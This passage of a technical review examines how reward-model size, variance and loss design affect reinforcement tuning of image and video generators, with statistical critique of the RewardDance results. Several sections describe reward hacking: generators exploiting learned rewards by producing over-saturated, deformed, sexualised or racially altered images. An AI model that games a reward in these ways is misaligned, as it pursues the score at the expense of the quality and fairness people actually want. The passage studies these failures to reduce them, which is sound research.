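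Razin and colleagues also prove that the same reward model can have high variance with one language model and low variance with another. If the same holds for image generators, it might help explain why the 26B reward model improved Seedream so much more than FLUX. The published variance curves by size cover Seedream and Seedance but not FLUX, so they can't be used to test this.

### Spread between good and bad, and spread among the good

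Lian and colleagues found that a reward model can work better when its scores vary less among passing videos. On their pass-or-fail data, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss only trains the model to score passing videos above failing ones. It doesn't limit the difference between two passing videos' scores. If some passing videos share an irrelevant feature that the model has learned to score highly, their scores can be far higher than the rest, and a generator trained on the reward will learn to produce that feature.

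Their remedy, the win-tie loss, adds pairs of passing videos and treats each pair as a tie:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The training set had 350,000 pass-fail pairs and 150,000 of these ties. Lian and colleagues left out ties between failing videos, because one may be much worse than the other.

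HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, was tuned with DanceGRPO for physical plausibility and anatomically correct bodies. Human Fidelity, a metric from the automatic benchmark VBench2, averages scores for people's anatomy, clothes and identity. Another reward model, VideoAlign, scores motion quality.

| Training pairs | Reward model accuracy (%) | Human Fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
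| Generator before tuning | – | 0.8426 | −0.0980 |
| Pass-fail only | 77.63 | 0.8693 | 0.1719 |
| Pass-fail, plus ties between passing videos | 78.27 | 0.8999 | 0.3302 |
| The same, plus ties between failing videos | 77.78 | 0.8700 | 0.0690 |

The win-tie loss barely changed accuracy but more than doubled the gain in Human Fidelity. It also raised Human Fidelity from 0.8666 to 0.8861 when Lian and colleagues took the score from the word "yes" instead of their own scoring layers. Because the loss helped with both scoring methods, a lucky training run is a less likely explanation.

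It is less clear that the improvement came from preventing hacking. About four fifths of the extra gain in Human Fidelity came from identity, which rose from 0.7861 to 0.8601. Anatomy, the part closest to what the reward was meant to improve, rose only from 0.9153 to 0.9164. Both measures are automatic, and the comparison doesn't include human ratings over the course of training.

Suppose a GRPO group has two passing and two failing videos, and a reward model without ties scores them 8, 3, −1 and −2. Their advantages are about 1.5, 0.3, −0.8 and −1.0, so training strongly favours one good video and gives the other little weight. If ties pull the two passing scores to 3.2 and 2.8, the advantages become about 1.1, 0.9, −0.8 and −1.2, and training favours both good videos. The benefit disappears when all the videos in a group pass, because normalisation then enlarges the small differences that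 remain.

Lian and colleagues also tested the cross-entropy term that Wu and colleagues add when training their pointwise reward model. This term trains the model to classify each video as a pass or a fail. Adding it barely changed accuracy, which went from 78.48% to 78.32%, but cut the average gap between passing and failing videos from 3.72 to 2.97. The resulting generator was worse, with Human Fidelity falling from 0.8999 to 0.8826 and motion quality from 0.3302 to 0.1154.

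They argue that classification pushes scores towards two values and hides differences of degree. That would hurt most on hard prompts, where every video in a group fails and the generator has to learn from the least bad one. They also blame the smaller gap, but it can't be the cause alone, because shrinking every score by the same factor changes nothing in GRPO.

These results are compatible with Razin and colleagues' theory once the variance is split according to true quality $q$. For a single prompt,

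$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid q]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid q)\big]$$

The first term is the spread in reward between outputs of different quality, which the generator can learn from. The second is the spread among equally good outputs, which rewards irrelevant features. If a reward model scores two good videos 1 and two bad ones 0, its variance is 0.25. If it scores one good and one bad video 1 and the other two 0, the variance is still 0.25, but the reward is unrelated to quality.

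The win-tie loss reduces the second term while largely keeping the first. It suits qualities where a pass means nothing is wrong, such as correct anatomy. Lian and colleagues advise against using it for qualities like beauty, where one acceptable video can be much better than another and treating the two as equal would erase that difference.

Wu and colleagues' variance combines the useful spread, between passing and failing outputs, with the harmful spread among passing outputs. A larger reward model may well increase the useful part, since Lian and colleagues found a much wider gap between passing and failing videos from unfamiliar generators at 8B than at 1B. But they don't report the spread among passing videos at each size, and they apparently tuned generators with only one size of reward model.

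### Direct measurements in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured reward hacking by tracking the reward and true quality together. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of text responses, then used those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

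They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the tuned and original models give every response the same probability. For best-of-$n$ selection it follows directly from the number of samples, as $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

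Here $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ determines how quickly they fade. Each method has its own values. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d=\alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score rises to 1 at $d=2$, then falls back to its starting point at $d=4$, even if the reward being optimised keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve on up to 1,000 samples per prompt and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

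Larger reward models reached higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ could be held constant across sizes, so the benefit of a larger model came entirely from a lower $\beta$. Gold scores peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, which is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha=1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d=2.7$ to $d=4.5$ and raises it from about 1.4 to 1.8. A larger reward model therefore allowed more optimisation before quality fell, which is what Wu and colleagues claim for images.

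More training data also raised gold scores and reduced hacking. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons would be equally robust, even if they differed in size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. If they are right, size protects against hacking by making the reward model more accurate, and other ways of improving accuracy should help just as much.

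The experiment may make large reward models look harder to exploit than they are. The gold model and the smaller reward models trained on its labels shared the GPT-3 architecture, so increasing a reward model's size may simply have made it better at copying a similar model. The labels also had no noise and were correct by definition, unlike human choices.

A later text study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits results from methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. An image reward model could similarly rely on bright colours, but the study didn't test images.

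Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, concentrate on the amount of preference data. From a simplified theoretical model, they derive that the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. If $K$ is small, more optimisation helps. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation mainly risks exploiting errors. Doubling the data raises $\log M$ by only 0.69, so it justifies only a little more optimisation.

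They tested the data part of this formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Across that 500-fold range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%. For a 0.6B reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. A plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results clearly show diminishing returns but are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

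Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with 1.7B and 4B reward models, and the same type of curve fitted well. They varied size only as a robustness check and their formula doesn't include it, but it could still have an effect. Their theory treats the quality of each response as independent of every other, so comparing two responses gives no information about responses outside the dataset. A large pretrained model is useful because it can generalise to such responses. They also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a language model, and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

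### What exploitation looks like in images

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test for images. They trained the generator Janus-Pro on several rewards and tracked other automatic scores during training. Training on HPSv2 led to over-saturated pictures with less accurate object placement, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Rewards from an object detector and a VLM trained to check alignment led to simpler scenes with the requested objects in the centre. Combining HPSv2 with the detector only partly solved these problems.

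Every reward also produced structural errors, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt, with one clean image and one containing such errors. They then checked which image each reward model scored higher, counting ties as half.

| Reward model | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
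|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

ArtifactReward, which they introduced, uses an untuned 7B VLM to check whether an image contains unrealistic errors, with a question refined automatically on about 200 labelled images. Adding it to HPSv2 raised the 1B generator's realism score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered its beauty score from 0.61 to 0.55. A reward that targets errors that the main reward model is known to miss can therefore reduce hacking without a larger reward model.

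These errors also show why variance in reward scores is a poor warning sign. HPSv2 preferred the clean image barely more often than chance, so a generator could produce more and more deformed bodies with little change in the average or variance of its scores.

Hong and colleagues varied the generator's size but not the reward model's. With HPSv2 as the reward, realism rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for the 1B version of Janus-Pro but fell from 0.55 to 0.47 for the 7B version. The larger generator was more realistic to begin with, so a crude reward had less room to improve it and more room to make it worse. In Gao and colleagues' text experiments, by contrast, a larger language model did not exploit the reward any more than a smaller one.

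Some exploitation is harder to see in a single picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reward models to adjust the starting noise of three fast generators without changing their weights. With PickScore as the reward, the share of images that a classifier marked as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects.

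In another test, they started from images of people of different races and used prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor". After optimisation, a CLIP-based classifier labelled many of the non-White subjects as White. The average share was 89.2% with HPSv2, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Some of this effect comes from the procedure itself, since the average was about 20% when they optimised only for fine detail, with no learned reward. PickScore, the reward model that sexualised images most, averaged about 21%, so it had almost no additional effect on race.

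Abdel Magid and colleagues compared different reward models, not different sizes of one design, so their results don't show whether a larger model would reduce these biases. Gao and colleagues' larger reward models reproduced the gold model's judgements more accurately, but those judgements were correct by definition. If human annotators tend to prefer sexualised images or White faces, a larger reward model could learn that preference more accurately instead of reducing the bias, and a generator that produced more such images would be optimising the reward as intended.

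The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says that small reward models for images are especially easy to exploit, but it supports this with only one paper, on restoring damaged photographs of faces.

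## How far can the scaling curves be trusted?

Wu and colleagues' results show that their 26B reward model trained better versions of Seedream and Seedance than their 1B model did. The results are too noisy to show what each step in between contributed, and they provide little evidence about how a 70B model would perform.

### A trend and a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from a model's size, its training data or the computation used. The usual form for size is a power law,

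$$L(N)=\beta N^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is an error or loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, and researchers fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to their results. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fits such a curve to the losses of text reward models, and size explains 98.9% of the variation. That figure, called $R^2$, shows only that the curve passes close to the points used to fit it. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), which studies models for searching documents, warns that a close fit doesn't by itself show that a formula can predict untested sizes. Its own formula predicted each omitted model size with an average error of 3.3%.

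*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) also tested its scaling curve on a model larger than those used to fit it. It fitted a power law to the median errors from five training runs at each size from 7.6 to 130 million parameters, then predicted the error of a 458-million-parameter model. The measured error was 2% below the prediction on one group of tasks and 8% above it on another. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n selection in text passed a similar test.

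Extrapolation can also work for scores that have a maximum. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted the benchmark accuracy of language models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than those used in the fit, with an average error below 3 percentage points. Wu and colleagues call their results on Seedream Lite "scaling laws", but they don't fit a formula or make a prediction for a held-out size.

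### How much could be chance

The image scores come from 240 prompts, and another 240 would have given somewhat different averages. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For an average score $\bar s$ between 0 and 1 on $n$ prompts,

$$\text{SE}\le\sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{240}}\approx 0.026$$

so a score near 80 out of 100 has a standard error of at most about 2.6 points. The error reaches this limit only if every prompt scores either 0 or 100. Partial credit lowers it, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out. If the scores of individual prompts had a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, the standard error would be 1.6.

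For two generators tested on independent sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference between their scores is up to $\sqrt2$ times that of a single score, or 3.7 points. A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error, or about 7 points here, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Using the same prompts for both generators usually lowers the error, because a hard prompt tends to pull both scores down and the effect partly cancels in the difference. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two generators' scores across prompts,

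$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the error of the difference falls from 3.7 to 2.6 points, and with $\rho=0.8$ it falls to 1.6. Miller recommends reporting this paired error along with the correlation. Wu and colleagues report neither, so the table shows how high the correlation must be for each gain to exceed 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% threshold. The calculation uses the largest possible error for each score.

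| Comparison | Gain in alignment | Standard error with independent prompts | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream, 1B to 26B | 9.9 | 3.6 | None |
| Seedream, 2B to 4B | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.69 |
| Seedream, 8B to 26B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.77 |
| FLUX, 1B to 26B | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.87 |
| Seedream, 4B to 8B | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0.91 |
| Seedream, 1B to 2B | 0.4 | 3.9 | Above 0.99 |
| Seedream, scoring layer to "yes" probability | 0.3 | 3.6 | Above 0.99 |

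Only Seedream's gain from 1B to 26B is clear without relying on shared prompts. Even FLUX's total gain from scaling is uncertain by this test. The 0.3-point gain from replacing the scoring layer is far too small to count as evidence for generative reward models.

But the true errors are probably well below these limits. FLUX's five scores all lie within 0.7 points of a straight line. If each score had an independent error of 2.9 points, the limit for scores in that range, the chance of such a close fit would be less than 1%. Partial credit and shared prompts have probably removed much of the noise, so FLUX's small upward trend may be real.

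For the video results, each comparison counts as +1, 0 or −1. If $g$ is the share of wins and $b$ the share of losses, the standard error of a GSB score is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{g+b-(g-b)^2}{n}}$$

With 300 prompts, one judgement per prompt and no ties, a score of +49% has a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. If 30% of the comparisons were ties, the error would be 3.9 points. The 26B model led the 1B model by 21 points for text-to-video and 18 for image-to-video. Both leads are more than twice the standard error of the difference, which is roughly 7.5 points if the prompts are independent. Neighbouring sizes differed by only 3 to 9 points, so no single step is clear evidence of improvement.

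The order of the results is better evidence than any single step. If the choice of reward model made no difference, all 120 possible orders of the five scores in a row would be equally likely. Both video rows rise at every step, as do Seedream's scores after training and with search. These rows aren't fully independent, since the same reward models may have contributed to several of them, but chance alone is unlikely to explain all four.

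A standard error based on prompts also leaves out variation between training runs, and Wu and colleagues report a single result for each size. If runs with the same reward model typically differed from their average by 1 point, the difference between two single runs would typically be off by 1.4 points. Seedream's 2.1-point gain from 4B to 8B would then be uncertain even with unlimited prompts.

### What a straight line predicts

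With $N$ in billions of parameters, the best-fitting lines for the two generators after ReFL are

$$S_{\text{Seedream}}=74.4+2.27\log_2 N,\qquad S_{\text{FLUX}}=71.2+0.55\log_2 N$$

Each doubling of the reward model's size adds about 2.3 points for Seedream and 0.55 for FLUX. Extending the lines to 70 billion parameters gives 88.3 for Seedream and 74.6 for FLUX.

A line fitted to only the four smaller Seedream models predicts 85.6 at 26B, close to the actual 84.8. But with only four points and this much scatter, the 95% prediction range is about 77 to 94. That range includes 81.6, the score with the 8B model, so the close match can't distinguish steady gains from gains that stopped at 8B.

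A fit to all five points gives a 95% range of about 84 to 93 at 70B parameters. The lower end is slightly below the 26B model's actual score. The range assumes the true relationship is a straight line, which can't hold indefinitely because the line passes the maximum score of 100 at about 2.5 trillion parameters.

A curve that can't pass 100 fits almost as well as the straight line. It is a power law, $100-S\propto N^{-0.165}$, in which each doubling of model size removes about 11% of the points still missing from a perfect score. It explains 95.6% of the variation in Seedream's scores, compared with 96.3% for the straight line, and predicts 87.0 at 70B. Five data points are too few to locate the real ceiling, which may be below 100 because some prompts are ambiguous and the generator may be unable to draw certain scenes however good the feedback is.

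The different slopes are a bigger problem for anyone hoping to apply the result elsewhere. The 95% range for the slope is 1.4 to 3.1 points per doubling for Seedream and 0.1 to 1.0 for FLUX, with no overlap. Seedream's slope falls to 1.2 when the reward model guides search instead of training. A developer with another generator would have no way to know which of these slopes to expect. An upward slope isn't guaranteed either, since Huang and colleagues' BAGEL scores slipped when the untrained reward model grew from 30 to 235 billion parameters.

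### What else changed with size

Wu and colleagues describe their backbones only as variants of InternVL and cite the report on version 2.5, *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*. That report gives these details:

| | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | InternLM2.5, 1.8B | Qwen2.5, 3B | InternLM2.5, 7B | InternLM2.5, 20B |
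| Vision encoder | 0.3B | 0.3B | 0.3B | 0.3B | 5.5B |
| Tokens in final training stage | 176 billion | 176 billion | 88 billion | 44 billion | 44 billion |

The earlier InternVL 2.0 models have the same jump in vision encoder size and also mix language model families, so these problems would remain if the reward models used that version.

The larger encoder can't explain Seedream's 6.7-point rise between 1B and 8B, because all four smaller models have encoders of the same size. It could explain some or all of the step from 8B to 26B, including the 9-point jump in out-of-domain accuracy. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* credits large vision encoders with reducing the data a VLM needs. Its 78B model, trained on a tenth as many tokens, outperformed Qwen2-VL-72B, which has a 0.6B encoder. The two models also differ in other ways, but the comparison makes it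 risky to attribute the whole 26B result to parameter count.

Separating the reward models by language model family removes the irregularities in the results:

| | Qwen: 1B | Qwen: 4B | InternLM: 2B | InternLM: 8B | InternLM: 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain accuracy (%) | 64.70 | 65.37 | 69.36 | 74.92 | 78.44 |
| Out-of-domain accuracy (%) | 69.10 | 71.92 | 69.59 | 71.94 | 80.90 |
| FLUX after ReFL | 70.7 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
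| Seedream after ReFL | 74.9 | 79.5 | 75.3 | 81.6 | 84.8 |

Every measure rises with size within both families. The 4-point drop in in-domain accuracy from 2B to 4B is about three times its standard error, so the change of language model is a more likely cause than sampling error. InternLM backbones may have suited Wu and colleagues' preference data better than Qwen backbones did.

With the models split the same way, Seedream's gains seem to have been slowing. Among the InternLM models, its score rose by 3.2 points per doubling between 2B and 8B, and by 1.9 per doubling between 8B and 26B, even though the 26B model also benefited from a larger encoder. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but these results weaken the case for a straight line up to 70B.

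The InternVL backbones were also trained unequally. In the final stage, which trains the whole model, the 1B and 2B models saw four times as many tokens as the 8B and 26B models because they made four passes through the data instead of one. This probably helped the smaller models, so it doesn't explain the larger models' advantage. Measured roughly as parameters times tokens, the 26B model still used about seven times as much computation in that stage as the 1B model.

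*RewardDance* doesn't give the amount of data, the learning rate, the computation or the number of settings tried for reward training at each model size. If every model was trained on the same pairs for the same number of passes, the 26B version used roughly 26 times the computation of the 1B version. That would be a reasonable test of size with equal data, but not of what a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of computation. If the developers adjusted the settings mainly for the largest model, the smaller ones would look worse than they are. Using identical settings isn't necessarily fair either, because the best learning rate can depend on size. InternVL's developers, for example, halved it for their 26B model.

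### Would taste scale like alignment?

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained text reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million preference pairs, which they inferred from votes on the StackExchange question-and-answer sites. All three models came from the Qwen2.5 family and were trained with the same learning rate and batch size, so the comparison of sizes is cleaner than in *RewardDance*.

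The team measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets during training. Six were objective, covering tasks such as mathematics and code where a program or answer key could check the answers. The 1.5B model failed to generalise to any of them. The 7B model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72B model improved on all six. On three adversarial sets, where the worse answer contained planted errors or went off topic, models of every size improved with more data.

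The three subjective sets contained judgements by website users, trained annotators and GPT-4. More training data didn't reduce the loss on these sets for any model. The 7B and 72B models did about equally well, but the 1.5B model differed clearly from both.

Size may still help with subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues found that the 72B model depended less on an answer's length and formatting, while some of the judges favoured long, heavily formatted answers. When the researchers corrected for those features, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on the two human-labelled sets, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's judgements. More data still didn't improve the results.

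The loss can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose 65% of people prefer the first answer in every pair. A model that scores the first answer 1 point higher has an average loss of 0.66, and one that scores it 3 points higher has a loss of 1.10. Both models pick the same answer every time, but the second is more confident than a 65% preference justifies. Wang and colleagues' correction for style also rescales the scores, which largely removes this problem.

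The alignment ratings in *RewardDance* are closer to the objective sets, because people can usually agree on whether a picture shows four dogs. The *WorldPM* results are consistent with a larger reward model helping with this kind of judgement, but they suggest that beauty and style may not improve as much. Because those results come from text, they don't show that a larger reward model would fail to learn visual taste.

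*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found clear gains from size on a subjective task, creative writing. The study trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and used them to tune language models that write stories. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, the largest produced the best 4B story-writing model. But the training labels and the final ratings both came from the same 32B model, so the judges were learning one model's preferences instead of the conflicting preferences of many people. Disagreement in the labels may therefore limit progress on subjective preferences more than the size of the reward model does.

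### A study that could settle the question

Raychev and colleagues varied the size of both the judge and the writer within one model family. Across 16 combinations, a simple formula based on the two sizes and the type of judge explained 95.2% of the variation in quality. For judges that didn't reason, doubling the judge's size corresponded to a gain of 136 Elo points, or winning about 69% of comparisons, under the 32B evaluator. They call the formula a description of their results, not a prediction, because they didn't average over repeated runs or test it on new sizes.

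For images, an experiment could separate the effect of the language model's size from that of the vision encoder's. An InternVL encoder trained with one language model can be attached to another without retraining the encoder, so researchers could combine both encoder sizes with Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters, all of which already appear in the InternVL 2.5 series. They would fit a curve to results from the three smaller models, then publish a prediction for the 72B model before training it. Adding one or two intermediate sizes would make the prediction much more precise.

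Each size of reward model would need versions with and without instructions, a reference image and training on explanations. Wu and colleagues tested reference images only on their 8B model, so it's unknown whether a small reward model with a reference image could match a larger one without it. Four sizes, four kinds of context and three runs of each would require 48 reward models, and each would have to train at least two generators. Every reward model should use the same reference images, or the larger ones might gain partly by choosing better references.

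Comparing reward model sizes fairly would require two budgets. The first would give every model the same preference pairs and the same number of tuning runs. The second would give every model the same total compute, so a small model could train for longer or average several ratings where a large one produces a single rating.

Generators may peak at different points, so the researchers would need blind human ratings throughout each run, as they would to test for reward hacking. In Raychev and colleagues' runs of about 460 steps, with 4B judges that reasoned in writing, the 8B writer peaked around step 130 and the 4B writer around step 320. Comparing only the final versions would have confused how good each writer became with how much it later declined.

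Raters should also score beauty and structure, and see many outputs together to judge variety. In one of the creative-writing runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version began with the same line, which an evaluator reading one pair at a time could easily miss.

The study would need far more than 240 prompts. Suppose the difference between two generators' scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 40 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gain, the researchers would need about

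$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\times40}{2}\right)^2\approx3{,}100$$

prompts. With a standard deviation of 25 points, about 1,200 would be enough. ByteDance's larger set of 377 prompts, which the *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* describes, would reduce the maximum standard error only from 2.6 points to 2.1.

Extra ratings of the same prompts are a poor substitute for more prompts. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) had ten experts check three images for each of 150 prompts, with about five yes-or-no questions per prompt, or 22,500 checks in all. If all those answers were independent, an 80% score would have a standard error of 0.27 points. If answers about the same prompt matched completely, the error would be 3.3 points. Such answers tend to agree but not completely, so the true error is somewhere in between. ByteDance showed that a large rating effort is possible by collecting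 more than 500,000 votes on pairs of images for *Seedream 2.0*.

The analysis should compare all the sizes together on the same prompts, rather than test each neighbouring pair separately. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models and can allow for related questions. Publishing the preference pairs and the scores for each prompt would let other researchers check the errors, which they can't do from the averages in *RewardDance*.
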